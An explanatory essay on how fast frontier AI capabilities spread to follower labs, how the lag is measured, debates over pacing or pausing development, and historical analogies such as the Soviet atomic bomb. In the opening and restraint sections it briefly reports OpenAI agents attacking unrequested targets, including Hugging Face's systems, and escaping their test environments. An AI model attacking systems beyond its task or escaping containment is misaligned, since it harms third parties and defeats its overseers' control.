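# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread to followers, and what that means for restraint

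## Leads, followers and restraint

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest level of capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The developer or country at the frontier is the leader, and those trying to catch up are followers. In late 2026 the leaders are American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The nearest foreign followers are Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The gap is usually given in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running collection of measurements, put the best freely downloadable models four months behind the best proprietary ones in May 2026.

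That distance became a political question in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. The obvious objection was that China would not slow down too. Unilateral restraint means slowing down, pausing or withholding a model without a matching promise from rivals. The case for it depends heavily on how fast those rivals would catch up, and by what route.

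### What a follower has to obtain

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, first to improve the model at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and later to improve it at tasks a computer can score, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

Frontier AI capabilities depend on compute, data, methods and skilled people. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Data includes text and code, as well as practice tasks, which companies now buy and sell. Methods cover how the network is designed and trained. Skilled people put the other three to use, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, learned by doing and not written down, such as what to try when a training run goes wrong or which promising experiment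 will waste a month. These inputs can partly substitute for one another. With a better method, a developer can get the same capability from fewer chips, and a follower with no experts to write practice problems can have a stronger model write them.

A follower can reach the leader's level either by getting the leader's weights or by training an equivalent model itself.

The first way, copying a model's weights, takes far fewer resources than training the model. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but its 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the data, methods or people that produced it, though they still need chips, and a great many of them to serve millions of users or run thousands of agents at once. Developers of open-weight models,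 such as Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, let anyone download the weights. Outsiders can use closed models only through the developer's service, which doesn't give them the weights.

A follower that takes the second way has to assemble all four ingredients. Its job is still easier than the leader's was, because it knows that the capability is achievable and roughly which direction worked, and it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Compute is harder to get than methods, because chips have to be manufactured, while papers and employees can carry methods across borders. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient.

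### Three measures of a lead

"The gap" between leader and follower can mean three things. The capability gap is the difference in their measured capability on a given date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped.

Suppose the leader scores 160 points on a test, the follower scores 148, and both gain two points a month. The capability gap is 12 points. The leader scored 148 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months.

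If the leader now stopped and the follower kept gaining two points a month, the follower would catch up in six months. That equals the calendar lag, so a third term would be unnecessary. But suppose only one of those two points comes from the follower's own work and the other comes from copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap shrinks. If it closes a twelfth of the remaining gap each month, the follower takes between three and four months to gain the first six points and nearly five to gain the last six. The catch-up time is then about eight months, compared with a calendar lag of six.

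The two can differ by much more. If the leader had recently sped up and covered its last 12 points in three months instead of six, the capability gap would still be 12 points and the follower would still need about eight months to close it, but the calendar lag would drop to three months. A short lag can therefore mean that the follower catches up quickly, or only that the leader has recently sped up.

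Real scores show a similar pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calls the calendar lag the "backward-looking gap" and the time until the follower reaches the leader's present best the "forward-looking gap". On an index that combines many tests, Kimi K3 stood about where the American frontier had been five months earlier. But if Chinese models kept to their trend, they would take about 11 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then. The second figure is a forecast, and it isn't quite a catch-up time, because the Chinese trend comes from years in which the American companies never stopped.

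All such figures average over very different skills. By the same analysis, Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier at coding but did worse on a set of hard mathematics problems than an OpenAI model seven months older. Outsiders also date a model from its announcement, but the developer has it earlier, so the frontier inside the companies is always somewhat ahead of the one outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

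### Own research and diffusion

In the example, the follower's progress had two parts: its own research, which would continue if nothing came from the leader, and diffusion, which comes from the leader's work through any channel. When two laboratories discover the same idea independently, the second discovery counts as own research, even if it looks like copying to outsiders.

It matters whether a follower advances through its own work or through diffusion, because diffusion depends on what the leader does. Two followers might each be 12 points and six months behind the leader, and each gaining two points a month. The first does all its own work, while the second only copies, closing about a sixth of the remaining gap each month. While the leader keeps advancing, nobody could tell them apart by their scores. If the leader stops, the first follower catches up after six months and then moves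 ahead. The second is still about four points behind after six months and keeps getting closer, but it never overtakes the leader because it can only copy what the leader has already done.

Real followers are somewhere in between, and capabilities reach them through several different channels. Anyone who can understand a published paper and has the necessary chips can use its methods. Open-weight models give followers a finished model to study and train further. Researchers who change employers, or go home after working abroad, take tacit knowledge with them, and sometimes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, with little more than access to the leader's service. Through espionage, they can steal weights, secrets or anything else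 the leader has tried to keep. Showing a model to the public might also count as a channel, since it inevitably shows followers that something works.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, draw a similar line for China. On one side they put homegrown capabilities, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data. On the other they put capabilities derived from the United States: smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models in their daily work. Their second group is wider than diffusion in the sense used here, and the difference matters for restraint. If every American laboratory halved its speed tomorrow, distillation would soon have less to offer, but smuggled chips would arrive exactly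 as before.

Techniques also spread from followers to leaders. Chinese laboratories have developed some that American ones now use in their own models, so a leader that closes every channel would itself lose access to useful techniques.

A leader can reduce diffusion by guarding its weights, publishing less and blocking users who harvest its outputs. It can also exercise restraint by producing less that is worth copying.

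### Three kinds of restraint

The mildest kind of restraint is to withhold a finished model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September over safety concerns. Withholding does not move the frontier back, because the developer can still use the model, including to build the next one. Outsiders cannot use the model, for good or ill, or distil it, though they can still steal it. For a leader that withholds a model, the time that matters is how long somebody else takes to release an equivalent.

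The second kind is slowing research, now called pacing, which means developing frontier AI below the maximum possible speed so that safety work can keep up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the example of capping the compute that companies use for research and development while they continue to deploy their existing models. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

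Anthropic has since taken two small steps of this kind on its own. It has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

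The third kind is a pause, in which the leader stops work on greater capability for a time. OpenAI has had to make short pauses because its agents escaped from their test environments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a much larger one. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard for an international agreement, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing. Amodei rejects any pause as infeasible and undesirable. The condition in the definition of catch-up time, "if the leader stopped", holds literally only under a pause. Under a slowdown, the follower needs longer to catch up because the leader is still advancing.

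The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. If Anthropic alone paused, OpenAI and Google would keep advancing the frontier, and Chinese companies would learn from them instead. A pause by every American company would therefore be very different, though it would still be unilateral from China's perspective.

### Two opposed arguments

The first argument is against restraint. Followers are months behind the leader in calendar time, and nothing obliges them to stop when it does. Within months of a halt they will have whatever capability the leader was afraid of, and they may handle it with less care. The halt therefore delays the danger only slightly, while the leader gives up its revenue, its military edge and its say over how people use the technology, and gains nothing in return. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker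 of the US House of Representatives, made a short version of this argument in September 2026 when he said that there can be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China.

Some people who badly want a slowdown agree that the American lead is short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. A short lead can therefore be a reason to race or to negotiate, but in both cases it counts against relying on restraint by one side.

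The second argument disputes what the lag means. Every measurement of it comes from a period when the leader was advancing, so the followers may be close because they are following. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI by itself, argues that if Chinese progress is tied to American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone without a treaty. The followers would still trail the slower leader. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is mostly a few social media posts. Amodei, writing from the leader's side, concedes part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

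A weaker version of the argument is that followers might well catch up after the leader halts, but later than the lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows with a formal model that this delay occurs because diffusion fades as the follower closes in on a leader that has stopped. Restraint still uses up the lead, but it gives more time than the first argument allows.

Both sides can agree on the lag to the month and still disagree about its cause. They therefore give different answers when tilmanr and Schaeffer ask, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" Nobody has observed that gap. It would be close to what the first argument predicts if most of the followers' progress comes from their own research, and close to what the second predicts if most of it comes from diffusion.

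Measuring that share exactly would not settle two other disagreements. One is about what the lead consists of. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which a few months of slower research would not use up. The other is about how much time is enough. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Lifland does not expect the problem to be solved that quickly, even with AI doing part of the safety research.

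## How far followers lag behind the best AI models

In 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones ranged from five weeks to ten months. Nearly all measure the lag in calendar time. The estimates differ mainly because people chose different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

### Working out a lag

A follower's calendar lag on a test is the time from the date a leading model first scored at least as high to the follower's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for every open-weight model that outscored all earlier open models. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent testing company compiles from a set of hard benchmarks, or standard test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

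GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, a capability gap of nine points.

By the same method, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. Those are the widest and narrowest gaps on yaroslavvb's list.

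A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, so an average over release days is lower than an average over all days. GLM-5.2, for example, was 104 days behind one day after its release, and its lag kept growing until somebody released a better open model.

The estimated lag also depends on how models are matched, because two models rarely have the same score. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it scored between two Anthropic models on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and the stronger Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. Matching K3 with Fable 5 gives a lag of 1.2 months, and matching it with Opus 4.8 gives 1.6. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also fitted smooth curves through each country's record, which gave a lag of 2.9 months. The curves are less sensitive to one lucky release, but they would also miss a real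 break in the trend.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI compares models on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more, and models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

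In October 2025 Epoch AI found that, since January 2023, open-weight models had reached a given score an average of 3.5 months after closed ones. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the lag varied widely over time. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in the summer of 2024.

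In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag again, this time with a different method, and got four months, or 8 index points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It tested significance by randomly resampling the benchmark scores many times and recomputing the index each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these reruns.

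That rule is generous, since a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch required the open model to actually score higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. A rough check also supports the longer figure. Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

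The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the method had changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

Epoch AI separately tracks the gap between the United States and China from 2023 to around the end of 2025. Every frontier model in that period was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point, a stricter rule than the one behind the four-month figure for open-weight models. Meta's Llama models, which were ahead of every Chinese model in the early years, also shortened the open-weight lag. Since then, nearly all the leading open models have been Chinese, so the two comparisons have become almost the same.

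American companies also trail one another. Measured against the index's trend since April 2024, Google DeepMind has been as much as seven months behind, and xAI as much as eleven and a half. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed much closer together. Since late 2025, one or the other has released a new model every 51 days on average, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). If Anthropic alone held back, OpenAI would be a few weeks behind.

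### The newest estimates

Most estimates published in the autumn of 2026 put followers between two and six months behind the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, a group that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. For closed models that length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

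On 1 December, Hugging Face published its autumn report. It found the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Two days later, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put a Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and an American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

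### Tests the developer has not seen

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, found a much longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

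CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times DeepSeek's odds.

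The difference was very small in mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems on all three tests and slightly beat Opus 4.6. It was large on two benchmarks whose questions are not public. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46, 63 and 79 per cent respectively.

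A comparison in the spring of 2026 measured, on each of 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first crossing a certain score and an open model crossing it. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The usual explanation is that followers tune their models to the public tests. They can do this without cheating, by training on many tasks that resemble the test, and some questions also leak into the text that models learn from. Hosting problems could make the lag look longer on private tests, because testers often run open models through outside companies, some of which serve a slightly degraded version. But CAISI hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag.

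Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. One of CAISI's public benchmarks consists of hard hacking challenges, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored only 32 per cent on it (estimated by CAISI from part of the test), against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. The easy mathematics tests also can't show much difference between models that all solve more than 90 per cent of the problems. So followers probably lag further on private tests partly because those tests are harder or measure skills that followers lack.

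### One model, many lags

Skills spread unevenly, and researchers have measured this best in security work. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on two kinds of hacking task. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The second was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it.

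GLM-5.2 did as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. The institute trusts the second result less because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep track of a long task.

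CAISI tested GLM-5.2 too. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. Z.ai itself had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. These comparisons give one model very different lags on its release day:

| Basis of comparison | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
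|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| All cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

In October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open model on a cyber version of Epoch's index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, puts the lag at six to seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test unrelated to hacking, in which Epoch AI showed models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and measured how well they could reason about the assembly. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

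Kimi K3 had the most confusing reception. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for the model, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. It also came first in a public contest for building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the announcement and recalled that US officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six to 12 month lead. The headline was roughly right about web pages, but Moonshot's list had no cyber tests and hardly any serious mathematics, and more than half of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index falls on agent tasks and short coding problems. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model's hacking skills and found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

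### Models that nobody outside can test

Followers look closer to the leaders than they are because outsiders can't test the models that leaders keep to themselves. Epoch gives this as one of two reasons its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. The other is the tuning of models to public tests.

Release dates distort the lag in a similar way. What people usually want to know is how long after the leader a follower was able to build something, and for that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it has to come out:

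development lag = release lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader spends 114 days on testing before release and the follower spends 30. A release lag of four months then corresponds to a development lag of almost seven months. The 114 days is Cloutier and colleagues' estimate for Claude Fable 5, which assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind it, in mid-February. The 30 days is only an illustration, because nobody outside the Chinese companies seems to know their delays.

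Cloutier and colleagues also use such delays to answer the objection that open models only seem to be catching up faster because American companies now test for longer. OpenAI had already held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it in 2023. If these two models are typical, the leaders' delays have become shorter, and development lags have fallen by even more than release lags.

Averages of past lags are also biased, because they include a lag only once a follower has closed it. AISI makes this point about its own finding that GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February. The finding doesn't show how soon an open model will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that takes a year, the average won't include that long lag until the year is over.

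### Is the gap shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They say the time has halved with each era, but this trend rests on only three data points, and they chose the starting models after the fact. If they start the agent era with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the time is six months. They also admit that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

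AISI's cyber results also suggest that the gap is shrinking, and they are stronger evidence because the institute ran similar tests in both years. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, compared with four to seven in 2026. Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year.

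Other evidence suggests the gap is widening. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it has since grown on both public and private tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended both countries' trend lines and found that they never meet on Epoch's index but cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a prediction, though, and the lags measured the following week were no longer than usual.

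The lag fell a great deal between 2023, when nobody in China had matched GPT-4, and early 2025. Since then it has risen and fallen as new models come out, with no consistent trend across tests. A strong release from either side can change the lag by two or three months. Establishing a trend would require results from several release cycles on the same private benchmarks, and so far only AISI has published something close to that.

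### Which lag to use

A company choosing a model for ordinary office work or coding can use the Artificial Analysis lag figures of one to four months, since that index gives more weight to such everyday tasks.

A developer deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model needs to know how far followers lag in the dangerous skill, measured on tests they have not tuned their models for. For hacking, the lag is four to seven months, which is also about how long defenders have to prepare. Capabilities take longer to reach people without a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. Once a small model catches up, anyone with a good gaming computer can run it at home, where no company can monitor them or cut them off.

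The average of seven months and CAISI's estimate of six to eight months are better guides to the gap between the United States and China than the two to five months in the latest headlines. Any difference in testing time before release adds to this gap.

A leader considering a pause needs to forecast when followers will catch up. The estimate that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview is based on the trend of the Chinese frontier as a whole. Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than that trend, and if each continues on its own trend, both will match Mythos Preview in a little under nine months, at the end of December 2026.

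## How long it took to copy earlier industrial and military technology

Chinese AI companies have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. No follower got that close in the six military cases below, but a lag of months is not unusual in ordinary manufacturing. Economists have found that rivals take months to find out about a new technology and years to make it themselves, while whole countries take decades to use it.

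### Imitation in industry

The economist Edwin Mansfield did the best-known work on how fast firms copy each other. In 1985 he published a survey of 100 American manufacturers on how quickly their secrets got out. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked leaked within about a year.

Later researchers got longer times by measuring citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, looked at how long firms took to cite each other's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These figures don't really contradict Mansfield's, because somebody has to read the work, use it and then publish something of their own before a citation appears.

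Knowing what a rival has built is also not enough to be able to build it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They compared the innovator's cost and time with the imitator's, from the start of applied research until the product went on sale. Imitators spent about 65 per cent as much money and 70 per cent as much time as innovators.

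Copying times and costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products and had not disclosed it in any patent. Patents were a weak barrier to copying. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and firms thought that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11 per cent.

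Mansfield's imitation time measures roughly the same thing as catch-up time for AI, and it can differ greatly from the calendar lag. Suppose a firm takes 36 months to develop a product, and a rival needs 70 per cent of that, or about 25 months. If the rival waits until the product goes on sale, it will finish about 25 months behind. But if it hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once, it will finish in month 40, four months after the leader. A short lag may therefore mean only that the follower started early.

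It takes far longer for a technology to come into use across the world. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Records seldom show when a country first used something, so they inferred the date from the shape of the later growth curve. In simplified form:

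y(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn date the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788. They estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. About a third of the country and technology pairs gave no usable estimate, sometimes because the formula implied adoption long before the technology was invented.

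Newer technologies spread faster. In the same draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found average lags of 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years, but they counted from the first silicon cell in 1954, when solar electricity was far too expensive for ordinary use.

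Many of the countries with these long lags never tried to make the technology and bought it when they could afford it. The lags are a reasonable guide to when people everywhere will use AI, but a poor guide to when a rival laboratory will match a model.

### Six weapons

Military technology is a closer comparison, because the followers were rich or ruthless enough to try hard to copy it. Each row of this table compares when two countries reached the same milestone.

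| Technology and milestone | Leader | Follower | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4.1 |
| B-29 bomber and its copy, the Tu-4, first flight | United States, September 1942 | Soviet Union, May 1947 | 4.7 |
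| Missile with separately aimed warheads, first test | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | about 5 |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | about 33 |

The length of the lag depends on which milestone is used. China's J-20 entered service 33 years after the first American stealth aircraft, the F-117, but only about 11 years after the F-22, the American fighter it most resembles. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, but by the end of 1950 it had about five bombs and the United States had about 300.

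Some followers developed the same idea independently. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete by carrying only big guns and using steam turbines. The US Congress had authorised two all-big-gun ships in March 1905, seven months before Britain laid Dreadnought's keel, but they did not enter service until 1910. The Americans had reached the main idea on their own and built more slowly, though to an outsider it would have looked as if they had taken three years to copy the British.

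The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is an unusually clear case of copying. American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Stalin kept them. In June 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft exactly. Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured every piece, and their copy flew less than two years later. But Boeing had needed only about two years from the order for prototypes to the first flight. Having a complete aircraft to copy saved hardly any time, because the Soviet engineers still had to learn to manufacture the parts. Soviet mills, for example, did not roll aluminium sheet in the right thicknesses, since the Americans had worked in inches. For the engines, the most difficult part, Tupolev used a Soviet design descended from American engines built under licence in the 1930s.

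### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before it had a bomb project. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a 2001 report for the US Air Force Academy, calls their pre-war research the scientific foundation of the project. But they knew little about other countries' work. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, they learned of the American and German programmes from a newspaper article in 1940.

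In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. A copy of the British committee report that judged a bomb feasible also reached Moscow, almost certainly through John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1942, as German armies advanced into the Soviet Union, Stalin consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, then decided to resume nuclear research. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the stolen material and passed ideas from it to his colleagues without revealing where they came from.

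The Soviet bomb effort stayed small until Hiroshima. Then Stalin made it the country's first priority and put Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge. By that time Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had told Soviet intelligence about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Beria received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Fuchs was one of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Historians identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only decades later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

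The Soviet Union had the American bomb design within three months of the first American test but needed almost four more years to build its own bomb. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, explains that the project was slowed most by a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had quietly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, so Soviet geologists had to search Central Asia for more. Soviet teams also seized over a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Kurchatov later told a colleague that these compounds had saved about a year, which is similar to the time most historians think the spies saved.

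The Soviet project was about four years behind the American one at every stage, which shows how little the design alone did to close the gap. Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, 49 months after Enrico Fermi's in Chicago. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium in quantity started in June 1948, about 45 months after the American one. The first Soviet bomb, which Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes as a near copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, exploded on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

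Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project range from one year to at least three. Holloway thinks it saved one or two. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two for all the spies together, and Babel, a Ukrainian news site, credits Fuchs alone with at least three. Three years looks too high. Soviet physicists also developed their own design, lighter and more powerful than the American one, and tested it in September 1951. By then they had learned from copying the American bomb, so the date doesn't show exactly how long they would have taken alone. But if their own design would have been ready in 1951 or 1952 anyway, stolen drawings could not have brought the first test forward by much more than two years.

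The Americans took about three and a half years to build an atomic bomb in their crash programme. The Soviets took four, counting from August 1945, even though they had the design. The imitation time was therefore about 115 per cent of the innovation time, well above Mansfield's average of 70 per cent. Gordin adds that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Americans did.

Most Americans who forecast the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb guessed too late, and those with the most access to secret information often made the largest errors. Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 or 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted five years, which meant 1951. The first American intelligence estimate, in October 1946, predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. Two years later the agency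 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

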